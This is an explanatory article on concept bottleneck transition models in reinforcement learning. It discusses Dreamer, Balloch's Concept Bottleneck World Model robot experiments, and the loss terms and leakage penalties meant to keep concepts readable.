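# Concept bottleneck models as transition models in reinforcement learning

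## Transition models, concepts and bottlenecks

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by trying actions in an environment and receiving numerical rewards. Many agents also learn a transition model, a function that predicts the next state or observation from the environment's current state and an action. This function is usually a neural network, and the numbers inside it have no agreed meaning. A concept bottleneck transition model is meant to address this by requiring predictions to pass through a list of named properties, such as "the door is open", which a person can read, compare with the environment and overwrite.

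The idea joins two older lines of work. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber in which a controller came with a second module, which he called the world model, that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. The term now usually covers a learned transition model together with the parts that encode observations and predict rewards. The other line comes from image recognition, where systems from 2009 already identified faces and animals from attributes that people had chosen. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived that approach for deep networks under its current name.

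### Environments and rollouts

As an example, an agent moves on a grid of square cells with a wall down the middle and a locked door in the wall. A key is in the left-hand room and the goal is in the right-hand one. The agent can step in four directions, pick up the key, or try to open the door when standing in front of it. Researchers test real agents on similar grids. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) uses one where a red triangle has to reach a green box and only a yellow key opens the door.

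A Markov decision process describes such a task with four parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, and a transition function P that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. In the grid, a state records where the agent and the key are and whether the door is open. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent looks for one with a high expected return. The return is rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

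Often the agent cannot observe the whole state. If its camera shows only the nearest cells, the agent can no longer see whether the door is open after it walks away. Researchers call this partial observability, and they extend the formal model with a set of observations and a rule for how the hidden state produces them. The agent then needs a summary of what it has seen and done so far, called its latent state.

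How much a model uses its latent state depends on what other information it can predict from. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare three arrangements in *Textual Belief States for World Models*. A model can predict directly from the full history, with no explicit summary. It can form a latent state and predict from both that state and the history, in which case it may ignore the state. Or it can predict from the latent state and the action alone. They call this last arrangement strict mediation, and it matters for concepts because a readable state explains little if the prediction bypasses it.

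Model-free methods learn without a transition model, by adjusting a policy, or an estimate of how much reward each action will bring, directly from experience. Model-based methods also approximate P and R, and use the approximation to plan or practise.

The policy practices in rollouts. It picks an action in state sₜ, the model predicts sₜ₊₁, and the policy picks its next action from that prediction. The process repeats for a fixed number of steps. Rollouts use no real observations after the start, so the policy needs less real experience. However, Zidan and colleagues explain that an inaccurate model drifts away from the true environment over a long rollout, and the policy can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that a door opens for an agent without a key, a policy trained inside it will learn not to pick up the key.

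One-step accuracy is therefore a weak test. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves "simulator" for models whose rollouts stay coherent over many steps, respond sensibly to a changed action and respect the rules of the domain. A model can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, its rollouts might be coherent but stay the same whatever the agent does.

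### The Dreamer world model

Dreamer is a family of model-based agents. The third version, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) present in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, learned more than 150 tasks with a single set of settings and was the first agent to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human data. At each time step its world model does the following:

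1. A recurrent network updates a memory vector from the previous memory, the previous codes and the previous action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). This is the deterministic part of the latent state.
2. An encoder takes the new observation xₜ together with hₜ and outputs probabilities, from which the model samples a set of discrete codes zₜ. This is the stochastic part.
3. A dynamics predictor guesses the same codes from hₜ alone, without access to the observation. Its guess is ẑₜ.
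4. Several small networks, the prediction heads, take hₜ and zₜ and output the reward, a flag for whether the episode continues, and a reconstruction of the observation.

In the grid, hₜ could record that the agent opened the door ten steps ago, while zₜ adds information from the current image.

The training loss has three terms. The prediction loss penalises errors in the heads. The dynamics loss pulls the guess in step 3 towards the encoder's output. The representation loss, at a tenth of the weight, pulls the encoder's output towards the guess, so that the codes become easier to predict. On its own, the representation loss would favour codes that are trivial to predict and hold almost nothing about the image. Hafner and colleagues therefore switch off the second and third terms whenever the gap between the two distributions is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits).

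Step 3 makes imagination possible. The model starts from the encoding of a stored moment and predicts the following steps without images, using ẑₜ in place of zₜ. Two other networks train on these imagined steps: the actor, which is the policy, and the critic, which estimates the return. The model predicts 16 steps ahead, and the critic's estimate covers the return beyond that. In the real environment, the agent samples actions from the actor without searching ahead.

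The newest model in the family, Dreamer 4 (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025), replaces this recurrent design with transformers, the architecture behind large language models. It uses them both to compress video frames and to predict the compressed frames that follow.

Dreamer's recurrent design already satisfies strict mediation, since the heads and the next step use only the latent state from the past. Gao and colleagues note that classical world models with continuous latent states have this property by construction. But Dreamer lacks readability. If the door affects the images or the reward, the latent state probably encodes the door's status, but the loss doesn't tie that information to any particular entry of hₜ or zₜ.

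### The concept bottleneck

Koh and colleagues worked with classifiers and graders of images, with no environment and no actions. Their model has two stages:

c = f(x), y = g(c)

Here x is the input, c is a vector of concepts and y is the output. (This is Balloch's notation; Koh and colleagues swap the two function letters, using g for the first stage.) Each training example has labels for both its concepts and its output. The important restriction is that g receives only c.

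They tested this on two tasks. In one, the model graded the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays on a four-level scale by first predicting ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing. In the other, it identified 200 bird species from photographs by first predicting 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour. They also compared three ways of training. An independent bottleneck trains f and g separately, with g learning from the true concepts. A sequential one trains f first, then trains g on f's predictions, including their errors. A joint one trains both at once on a weighted sum of the concept loss and the output loss, so the output loss also affects how f predicts the concepts.

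The restriction reduced accuracy less than earlier work had led people to expect. On the x-rays, the joint bottleneck had a root mean squared error of 0.418, slightly better than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. On the birds, it misclassified 19.9% of photographs, against 17.5% for the ordinary network and about 24% for the independent and sequential versions. When Koh and colleagues moved the birds onto backgrounds that no longer matched those in training, the joint bottleneck did better than the ordinary network, misclassifying 48.2% against 62.7%. They add that this advantage depends on the concepts and on the shift, and that they would not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to help.

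It is easy to confuse a bottleneck with two weaker arrangements that also produce concept values.

A probe is a small model trained to read a concept from the activations of a finished network, and it does not constrain that network. Koh and colleagues found that linear probes recovered the concepts less accurately than the bottleneck did, with an error of 9% on the bird attributes compared with 3%. Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present, not whether the network uses it or how to change that concept alone.

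An auxiliary concept head is an extra output that the network learns alongside its main one. It shapes the network during training, and on the birds this variant had the lowest error of all, 16.2%. But the concept and the main output are computed separately from the same internal features, so overwriting the concept does not change the output. If Dreamer were given an extra prediction head for "door open", changing that head's prediction from "no" to "yes" would leave the next predicted image unchanged, even if the head were always right.

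With a true bottleneck, overwriting c changes the input to g and so can change the output. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention and stress that it changes a value inside the model, not the world. For example, setting "has key" to true shows what the model would predict if the agent had a key. Any direct connection from x to y, called a side channel, weakens this test because the prediction can then use the same information without going through c.

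The design depends on the strong assumption that the output is independent of x given c, as Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on concept bottlenecks. The concepts must therefore contain everything in the input that is relevant to the answer. When they don't, the missing information is either lost, which reduces accuracy, or it leaks through the concept values. Leakage is possible because these values are often real numbers. If a network outputs 0.93 for "red wing" on one species and 0.97 on another, the second stage can use the difference to help identify the species, even though both values indicate a red wing.

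Knab and colleagues also distinguish the choice and meaning of concepts from their grounding, which is how the model detects them in the data. Earlier work tended to conflate the two. Well-chosen concepts can still be badly grounded, as when a network learns to output "has key" whenever the agent stands in the corner where the key usually lies.

### From a label to the next state

A concept bottleneck can go in an agent's policy or in its transition model. In a policy, the concepts sit between the observation and the action, so they help explain why the agent acted. For example, it tried the door because "has key" and "at door" were both true. In a transition model, the concepts sit between the present and the predicted future, so they help explain the model's prediction of what will happen if the agent tries the door. Chu and colleagues treat the policy as a user of the world model rather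 than part of it, and either can have a bottleneck without the other. An opaque policy can train inside a readable model, and a readable policy, like the concept-based ones researchers have built for games, needs no transition model.

Where the bottleneck is placed affects which concepts are useful. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, automates the search for concepts that matter to an agent's decisions. Balloch argues that a world model is the easier place to start because objects and their relative positions are easier to name and label than the intermediate features of a policy, such as skills, which are hard to define precisely.

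For the grid, take three concepts: "has key", "at door" (the agent stands in the cell directly in front of the door) and "door open". If these make up the whole state, the two stages become

cₜ = f(xₜ), cₜ₊₁ = g(cₜ, aₜ)

Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, built a system of this form in which people write g as logical rules. One of their rules covers an agent in cell (1,2) that moves right: if cell (1,3) holds no wall, the agent is in cell (1,3) at the next step. The same pattern gives a rule for the door:

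has key and at door and action "open" → at the next step, door open

A full description of the transition also has to include what stays the same, here that the agent keeps the key and remains in front of the door. Three transitions look like this:

| Has key | At door | Door open | Action | Next has key | Next at door | Next door open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | open | yes | yes | yes |
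| no | yes | no | open | no | yes | no |
| yes | no | no | step right | yes | unknown | no |

The concepts determine the answer in the first two rows, as in an ordinary classification problem, but not in the third. Whether a step to the right brings the agent to the door depends on where the agent was standing, which none of the three concepts encodes.

A classifier's concepts need to predict only one label, but a transition model's concepts must also predict their own next values, because each prediction becomes the next input. Suppose the agent, key in hand, walks right along the row that leads to the door, and the training data contain steps from each of the three cells before "at door" equally often. A model with only these concepts can do no better than predict arrival with probability 1/3, which is correct on average over single steps. When it is rolled out from the farthest cell, however,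 the model gives a probability of arrival of 0.33 after one step, 0.56 after two and 0.70 after three, while the true values are 0, 0 and 1. Further training on the same concepts would not fix this.

The target can also be far larger than a label. Koh and colleagues predicted a grade or a species, whereas Dreamer's decoder reconstructs an image. A colour image at 64 by 64, the resolution Balloch gives as standard, contains 12,288 numbers. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, predicts only reward, value and policy, and Zidan and colleagues count it as evidence that reconstruction is optional. But when Hafner and colleagues blocked Dreamer's different training signals in turn, they found that its performance depended mostly on reconstruction and much less on predicting rewards. Three yes-or-no concepts can distinguish only eight situations, which is far too few to reconstruct the grid.

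A longer list helps, but it is hard to know when it is long enough. Balloch considers it unrealistic to expect features that people define in advance to cover everything relevant in a reinforcement learning environment. In a robot task, the list may include which objects are present but omit whether an object is visible or which one earns the reward. In Balloch's own grid, the environment changes partway through so that only a blue key opens the door. "Has key" was an adequate concept before the change, but afterwards it no longer predicts whether the door will open.

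One response is to name far more concepts. Andreoni and colleagues use a separate truth value for each kind of object in each cell, which removes the problem in the third row of the table. With the six kinds in their richer environment, a ten-by-ten grid would need 600 values, and the approach assumes that somebody knows the complete rules. The other response is to add a residual, a set of unnamed numbers in which the model can learn to record whatever the concepts omit. In the grid, the residual could record the agent's position, which would repair the rollout. It is also a side channel, because the architecture alone does not prevent it from recording whether the door is open.

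## A concept layer inside a neural world model

Balloch's Concept Bottleneck World Model (CBWM) puts a list of named concepts and a residual inside Dreamer. He designed it mainly to help agents adapt when their environment suddenly changes, with readability as a further benefit. In an ordinary neural network, the same neurons often serve several unrelated concepts, so training on a new task also alters knowledge that the agent could have reused. His example is a drone that has learned to follow cars along roads. If it then trains to follow other drones, it gradually forgets what it knew about roads and has to relearn it when a later task needs it. If each concept had its own place in the model, training might change only the concepts that the new task affects.

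### The concept embedding layer

The concepts in CBWM come from a concept embedding layer, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) designed for image classifiers in *Concept Embedding Models*. They were addressing concept lists that omit information needed for classification. A residual can restore the lost accuracy, but they found that it also made interventions on the concepts much less effective. They therefore represented each concept by a vector of m numbers, so that the extra capacity belongs to a named concept.

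For each concept, the layer does the following:

1. Two small networks read the classifier's internal features. One computes an active vector w⁺, for use when the concept is true, and the other computes an inactive vector w⁻, for use when it is false.
2. A scoring function reads both vectors and outputs p, the probability that the concept is true. Training compares p with the concept's label, so p is the part that a person can read.
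3. The layer mixes the two vectors in proportion to that probability: w = p·w⁺ + (1 − p)·w⁻.

The layer joins the mixed vectors for all k concepts end to end and passes the resulting k·m numbers to the next stage. In the original version, all concepts share one scoring function. *CDE* (2025), a paper on how reinforcement learning agents explore, describes the layer with a separate scoring function for each concept.

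Suppose m is 2 and the concept is "door open". For one image, the active vector is (0.9, 0.2), the inactive vector is (−0.5, 0.4) and p is 0.1. The layer passes on 0.1 × (0.9, 0.2) + 0.9 × (−0.5, 0.4) = (−0.36, 0.38). If a person who can see that the door is open intervenes by setting p to 1, the layer passes on the active vector, (0.9, 0.2), instead. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also replace p with the true label for randomly chosen concepts during training, so that the next stage responds to such corrections.

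The drawback is that the next stage receives a vector computed from the image instead of p. For another image with an open door, the active vector might be (0.9, 0.7). Both images have a p of 1, but the second entry differs, and that entry could encode where the agent is standing. This is leakage, and a vector can carry far more of it than a single probability can. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues regard the extra information as an advantage. They expected vectors to preserve more about the input than single numbers do, and they report accuracy better than or close to that of ordinary networks. But the extra information makes predictions harder to explain, because "door open: yes" may describe only part of what the vector carries.

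### One step through the model

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the layer not to need a residual. *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) moved the layer into image generators and added a residual back, because a list with hair colour, eye colour and skin tone leaves out most of what a generator needs to draw a face. The residual is one more vector of m numbers for unknown concepts, which makes the output m(k + 1) numbers long. Balloch's layer has the same form, for a similar reason.

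CBWM handles one time step as follows:

1. The encoder turns the camera image into the codes zₜ, and the recurrent network supplies the memory vector hₜ, as in Dreamer.
2. The concept embedding layer reads both. It needs the memory because a concept can concern something that the camera can't see at the moment, such as a mug inside a closed microwave.
3. The layer outputs k concept vectors and one residual vector. Joined together, they form the concept latent wₜ.
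4. The prediction heads read wₜ and output the image, the reward and the discount, a number that falls to zero when the episode ends. The policy also reads wₜ and chooses an action.

The world model's outputs and the policy therefore both depend on the same concepts. The layer can hold more unnamed information than the size of the residual suggests. With 20 concepts and vectors of 16 numbers, for example, the residual would make up only 16 of the 336 numbers, but each concept vector also has 16 numbers to express a single yes or no. Balloch adds a loss that discourages the residual from pointing in the same direction as the concept vectors, but this loss doesn't limit what else a concept vector can hold.

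### Whether the dynamics pass through the concepts

A transition model must also advance the state from one step to the next, which Dreamer does with a recurrent network. Balloch's text leaves unclear whether this network takes the concept latent or the original latent state as input.

Most of the evidence suggests that the recurrent update in CBWM takes the original latent state as input, rather than the concept layer's output. Balloch's background chapter and *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) give Dreamer's usual update in the same form, with the original latent state as input, and Balloch's chapter on CBWM gives no equation to replace it. He writes that the layer bottlenecks the prediction of rewards, discounts and observations, and he names the prediction heads and the policy as the parts that use its output. But he also describes the network after the bottleneck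 as predicting future states, which could include the recurrent update.

These readings correspond to two different models:

Concepts in the outputs only: hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, zₜ, aₜ)

Concepts in the dynamics too: hₜ₊₁ = f(wₜ, aₜ)

In both, the heads predict the image and reward from wₜ.

Whether the dynamics read the concepts matters when someone intervenes on a concept. Suppose the agent in the grid is facing the locked door and a person sets "door open" to true. If the concepts affect only the outputs, the predicted image for that step can show an open door. But the recurrent network still uses hₜ and zₜ, which encode a closed door, so the next predicted image will probably show the door closed again. The change can affect later steps only through the policy, which reads the concept latent and may now choose to walk forward. The model would then predict what happens when an agent walks into a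 closed door. If the dynamics also read the concepts, the next memory vector depends on the new value, and the door can stay open for the rest of the rollout.

If the recurrent network reads the original latent state, CBWM has a bottleneck for its images, rewards and actions but not for its transitions. The concept layer would then work like an auxiliary head with respect to the next state, so overwriting a concept would not change the transition. The model would still satisfy strict mediation, as Dreamer does, but its latent state wouldn't consist of concepts.

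Replacing zₜ with wₜ in the recurrent update alone would not fix this, because the network would still carry its memory hₜ forward as a side channel around the concept layer. Making the dynamics depend on the concepts would require routing the memory through that layer as well. One way to check such a model is to overwrite a concept, run a rollout with a fixed list of actions, and see whether the change lasts beyond the first step.

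### The robot experiments

Balloch tested CBWM in the simulator Robosuite, on a robot arm that picks up household objects and puts them somewhere else. The tasks are based on LIBERO, a collection of human demonstrations, and are hard to learn by trial and error. According to Balloch, none of the reinforcement learning methods that Robosuite's developers originally tried could fully solve picking and placing.

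LIBERO has no concept labels, so Balloch derived his own. For each kind of object, such as a bowl or a cup, a yes-or-no value records whether one is in the scene. His results also include a few states such as "grasped". The concepts do not record where an object is.

Training had three stages:

1. In pre-training, the model learned from LIBERO-90, which contains 50 demonstrations of each of 90 tasks, with at least 120 frames per demonstration. None of the later test tasks were among the 90. Experts seldom make mistakes, so a model that learns only from them sees little of what follows a bad action. Balloch therefore added ten recordings of random behaviour per task.
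2. In source-task training, the agent learned a single task by trial and error.
3. In adaptation, the task or its surroundings changed and the agent went on learning.

The dissertation gives conflicting lengths for the second and third stages. In the overview of the training procedure, they last ten million and one million steps. In the implementation details, online training lasts 500,000 steps, while the caption to the adaptation curves refers to performance after ten million steps.

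The simulator supplied the correct concept values in both stages, so CBWM received new labels while it adapted. A robot in a real kitchen would need another source for these labels.

Balloch derived the changed tasks from three base tasks. In the first, the robot puts tomato sauce in a basket. The changed versions replace the sauce with milk or butter, or make the robot unstack objects before it can reach the sauce. The second task is also to put tomato sauce in a basket, but the changed versions start the sauce in a second basket or farther away. In the third, the robot moves a black bowl from a stove to a plate, and the changed versions replace the bowl with cookies, put a cabinet in the way, or do both.

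Balloch planned to compare CBWM with three other models. DreamerV3 has no concept layer, so it would show how much the layer reduces performance. BWM has the layer but no concept labels or added losses, so it would test whether the layer's structure helps on its own. BWM+O also has no labels but includes the loss that separates the residual from the other vectors. CBWM has the labels and this loss, so an advantage over BWM+O would suggest that the labels matter.

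To show that the bottleneck matters, Balloch would have needed to compare it with a Dreamer model trained with an auxiliary concept head on the same labels. He argues that such a head might help an agent learn from scratch but would not help it adapt. This is plausible, since the outputs might not depend on the head, but the experiments don't test it. Concept labels could also help by improving the features that every part of the model shares.

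### Concept accuracy, images and an intervention

After pre-training, CBWM predicted the concepts with a mean accuracy of 91.9% on validation data, and accuracy was above 75% for most concepts. Many of the objects were small, and other objects sometimes hid them completely. Balloch chose the training settings partly to keep concept accuracy above 80%, so the high mean partly reflects that choice. The mean is also weaker evidence of grounding if many of the objects are rare, because a model can score well on a rare object by always predicting that it is absent.

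Balloch judged the predicted images by eye. He found that they reproduced the main objects faithfully, with some differences in detail, and concluded that the concept layer had little effect on image prediction. He reports no measure of image error, so it is hard to say how much detail the model lost. The images also can't show how much the concepts contributed to the predictions. A concept for the presence of a bowl doesn't specify the bowl's position, so the decoder must get the position from the residual or from the unnamed content of the concept vectors.

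Balloch announces a test of interventions in the main chapter and reports a small one in an appendix. In a scene with moka pots and no pan, he set the moka pot concept to zero, and the pots faded from the predicted image. He then set the pan concept to one, and a pan faded in. This is good evidence that the image decoder used those two concepts in that scene, since an auxiliary head could not have produced the effect.

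One scene cannot show how often interventions work. Ismail and colleagues tested a similar layer in several kinds of image generator and found that interventions often failed. The generators included variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few random codes and reconstruct it, much as Dreamer's encoder and decoder do. For each concept, they took 1,000 generated images in which a separate classifier did not detect the concept, switched the concept on, and counted how often the classifier detected it in the new image. With eight facial attributes, the autoencoder with a concept layer succeeded 16.3% of the time, compared with 5.9% for a standard autoencoder that takes the desired attributes as an extra input. With all 40 attributes, the rates were 15.5% and 5.3%.

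The concept layer was clearly better than the usual method, but most attempts still failed. These rates come from images of faces and may not apply to a robot's kitchen, since removing a whole object could be easier or harder than adding a smile. But they make it risky to generalise from the moka pots. Balloch's test also covered only the predicted image, so it doesn't show whether an intervention would persist into the next step.

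### Adapting to a changed task

Averaged over all the tasks, CBWM and BWM+O adapted faster than BWM and reached higher returns, though the results for BWM+O varied widely. The advantage of CBWM depended on what had changed:

| Change | CBWM compared with BWM and BWM+O |
|---|---|
| The robot has to grasp a different object | Adapted better |
| The target object starts in a different place | About the same |
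| The robot arm starts nearer to the target or farther from it | About the same |
| Another object blocks the robot's path, or no longer does | Adapted more efficiently |

Naming the objects helped when the objects changed but made little difference when only positions changed. Balloch attributes the second result to the lack of location information in the concepts, and suggests that improving those cases might require concepts for positions. This fits the grid example, where a model without the agent's position could not predict when it would reach the door. The pattern also makes his account more believable than the averaged curves alone do, because if the labels had improved CBWM in general, it would probably have done better on changes of position too.

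Balloch wanted to show that CBWM adapted faster because it preserved more of its knowledge. To measure this, he took the vector for each concept before and after adaptation and calculated the cosine distance between them:

distance = 1 − (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The vectors changed least in CBWM. They also stayed fairly stable in BWM+O, which uses no labels. Balloch takes this as a hint that a model might be able to discover concepts on its own. In CBWM, the concepts that the new task affected changed more than the others, as he had hoped.

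The measure can indicate forgetting when none has occurred. Suppose that a vector changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) during adaptation. The distance is 1, the same as for two unrelated vectors. But if the next layer swaps the weights it gives to the two entries, its output stays the same and the model has forgotten nothing. This matters most for BWM, because no labels tie its vectors to particular concepts. A large change in its seventh vector doesn't mean that it forgot the seventh concept on Balloch's list. In CBWM, the concept loss continues to train each vector on the same labelled concept throughout adaptation, which should keep the vectors somewhat stable. A more direct test would measure how accurately each model's features identify the unchanged objects before and after adaptation. Without one, the results show that CBWM had more stable vectors and adapted better to some changes, but not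 that the stability caused the better adaptation.

Neither the results nor the appendices give a numerical score for DreamerV3 on these tasks, although Balloch writes in the dissertation's abstract that CBWM maintains "competitive task performance". He explains that he left DreamerV3 out of the comparison because it has no separate concept vectors. That is a good reason not to calculate cosine distances for it, but he could still have compared its learning curve, since every agent has a return.

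BWM is at best a partial substitute for a Dreamer baseline. Balloch expects it to train like DreamerV3 apart from some extra linear units, but the experiment doesn't test this. If the added layer makes learning harder, both BWM and CBWM could perform worse because of it. CBWM could then outperform BWM and still do worse than the Dreamer model Balloch built it from.

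## Training objectives and labels that keep concepts readable and distinct

CBWM's concept vectors have room for much more than a yes or a no, so whether they stay readable depends on the training loss and the labels. Balloch trains the whole model at once on a weighted sum of three losses:

L_total = L_task + β_con · L_con + β_orth · L_orth

The task loss is the usual Dreamer loss, which penalises poor predictions. On its own, it would let the model store useful information anywhere in the concept latent, regardless of the concepts' names. The concept loss counters this by pulling each concept's probability towards its label. The orthogonality loss pushes the residual vector away from the concept vectors so that the residual doesn't duplicate the named concepts. The weights β_con and β_orth control how much these two losses count relative to the task loss.

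### The concept loss

Balloch describes the concept loss as binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels. If cᵢ is the label of concept i (1 for present, 0 for absent) and pᵢ is the predicted probability, then

binary cross-entropy = −Σ [cᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

The formula he prints has only the first half:

L_con = −Σ cᵢ log pᵢ

An absent concept has cᵢ = 0, so it adds nothing to the printed loss, whatever the model predicts. Suppose a scene contains a mug but no bowl and no pan. A good model gives the mug, bowl and pan probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and a bad model gives all three 0.9. The printed loss is 0.105 for both models, but binary cross-entropy is 0.316 for the good one and 4.71 for the bad one. A model could reduce the printed loss to zero by assigning probability 1 to every object in every scene.

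The printed formula suits labels where exactly one option is true, because the options' probabilities then sum to 1 and raising the right one lowers the others. Balloch calls his loss a negative log likelihood over "one-hot" predictions, which means this kind of label, but his scenes can contain several objects at once. The formula would also work if each concept had its own pair of options, "present" and "absent", and the sum covered both, which would make it equal to binary cross-entropy. The trained model's high concept accuracy suggests that the code did something like this, since a model that always answered "present" would be wrong about every absent object.

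### The orthogonality loss

For a single training example, the printed orthogonality loss is the average overlap between each of the k named concept vectors wᵢ and the residual r:

L_orth = (1/k) Σ |⟨wᵢ, r⟩|

Ismail and colleagues introduced the loss for image generators. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) also uses it and defines the angle brackets as cosine similarity, which is 0 for vectors at right angles. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the loss as a way to make the unknown part encode different information from the known concepts.

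Balloch writes that the term pushes concepts apart. As printed, however, it never compares one named concept with another:

| Vector for "door open" | Vector for "has key" | Residual | L_orth |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.7 |

The loss is zero in the first row, where the two concepts are identical, and high in the second, where they are as different as possible. No other residual would bring the second loss below 0.5, because in two dimensions no vector is at right angles to both concepts. The loss can reach zero only if the concept vectors leave at least one direction free for the residual. With 20 concepts and vectors of 16 numbers, the concepts would have to fit into 15 dimensions for the loss to reach zero, so it might even push them slightly closer together.

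The orthogonality loss doesn't fully separate the residual from the concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* describes the loss as a way to prevent the unknown concepts, which make up the residual, from being mere transformations of the known ones. But the residual can still duplicate a known concept. For example, the vector for "door open" and the residual could be (1, 0) and (0, 1) when the door is open, and (−1, 0) and (0, −1) when it is closed. The two vectors are always at right angles, so the loss is zero, yet the door's state can be read from the residual alone. A decoder that did so would ignore any intervention on the concept.

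The named concepts in CBWM stay distinct mainly because of their labels, since concepts with different labels need different probabilities. If a bowl and a plate appeared in exactly the same training scenes, their labels would be identical and neither loss would separate them. BWM+O has no labels, so if Balloch's code matches the printed formula, no loss separates its concept vectors. In that case, their stability is weak evidence that a model can discover concepts on its own, because the vectors could be stable and still largely duplicate each other.

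A loss that compares every pair of concepts would fix the problem in the first row of the table. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) uses one for concept directions, which are directions in a network's internal features that each stand for a concept. If the rows of a matrix C are these directions, scaled to length 1, the loss is

L = ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix and the double bars mean the sum of squared entries. This gives 2 for the identical concepts in the table and 0 for the distinct ones. The paper warns that too much weight on this loss will probably produce random directions that are at right angles to each other but no longer point to their concepts. *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (2023) applies a similar idea while training image classifiers, and also draws together examples that share a concept. Other designs call for other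 training signals, such as losses from temporal logic where people write the transition rules, or rewards against redundant facts where the state is a written list.

### Leakage and a penalty against it

Even distinct concepts can leak, because the concept loss makes sure that a concept can be read from its representation, but not that the representation contains nothing else. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) therefore argues that the standard design doesn't impose a real bottleneck. In the worst case, the representation of "door open" could encode the entire image and still predict the state of the door perfectly.

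Leaking extra information through the concepts lowers the task loss whenever the concept list is incomplete. Training therefore probably favors leakage more strongly in CBWM, which has to reconstruct whole images, than in the image classifiers that Almudévar and colleagues studied.

Their remedy, the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model, adds a penalty on leakage. Let x be the image, c the true value of one concept, and z the representation of that concept, which can be a number or a vector. They measure leakage as I(Z; X | C), the information that z gives about the image to someone who already knows c. It is zero when z depends on the image only through c. This quantity is hard to calculate directly, so they derive a substitute:

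1. The leakage equals the average of KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z|c)). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when they are the same. Here p(z|x) is the encoder's output for one image, and p(z|c) is the mixture of its outputs over all images with the same concept value.
2. Nobody knows p(z|c), so they introduce a simple distribution q(z|c) that depends only on the concept. The leakage then equals the average of KL(p(z|x) ‖ q(z|c)) minus the average of KL(p(z|c) ‖ q(z|c)).
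3. The subtracted term can't be negative. The average of KL(p(z|x) ‖ q(z|c)) is therefore at least as large as the leakage, and lowering it lowers a ceiling on the leakage.
4. They take both distributions to be normal with a variance of 1. The encoder's is centred on f(x) and the other on a target g(c). The divergence then reduces to half the squared distance between the centres:

penalty = ½ ‖f(x) − g(c)‖²

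The target for a yes-or-no concept is 3 when the concept is true and −3 when it is false. Suppose two images both show an open door, but the encoder gives 2.1 for one and 3.9 for the other, and the difference encodes where the agent stands. Each image has a penalty of 0.405, and training pulls both values towards 3. The model also adds random noise to z, which makes any small remaining difference harder to use. The full training loss is the task loss, plus β times the concept loss, plus γ times this penalty.

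To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues left some attributes off the concept list and measured how much the representations still revealed about them. They trained one network to predict each omitted attribute from the true concepts alone and another to predict it from the concepts and the representation. Leakage is the share of the uncertainty about the attribute that the representation removes. The table covers omitted attributes that were relevant to the task, and its third column is for the concept embedding layer, the type that CBWM uses:

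| Images | Leakage, ordinary network | Leakage, concept bottleneck | Leakage, concept embeddings | Leakage, minimal model with the largest γ | Task accuracy, concept bottleneck | Task accuracy, minimal model with the largest γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (rendered objects) | 35.0% | 28.1% | 43.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (rendered objects) | 45.5% | 18.1% | 15.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
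| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 19.8% | 18.5% | 27.2% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The penalty removed the measured leakage from the rendered scenes but hardly reduced it on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult for highly varied images. Even with the largest γ, concept accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point compared with the standard bottleneck. The lower task accuracy therefore comes mainly from losing information outside the concept list, and they argue that it shouldn't count against the method. On MPI3D, for example, the task is to name an object's shape, and the concepts, such as its colour and size, provide little information about shape.

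The standard bottleneck also kept information that its task didn't need. On Shapes3D, it removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the object's orientation. The minimal model removed none at any of the three values of γ tested.

One result suggests that the measure misses some leakage. With the smallest γ on Shapes3D, measured leakage fell to 2.5%, but task accuracy stayed at 100%. The concepts alone seem to support an accuracy of only about 30%, roughly what the model reached with the largest γ, so with the smallest γ the representation must still have carried extra information about the answer. The test measured leakage of the floor and wall colours, and the representation may have encoded the shape instead.

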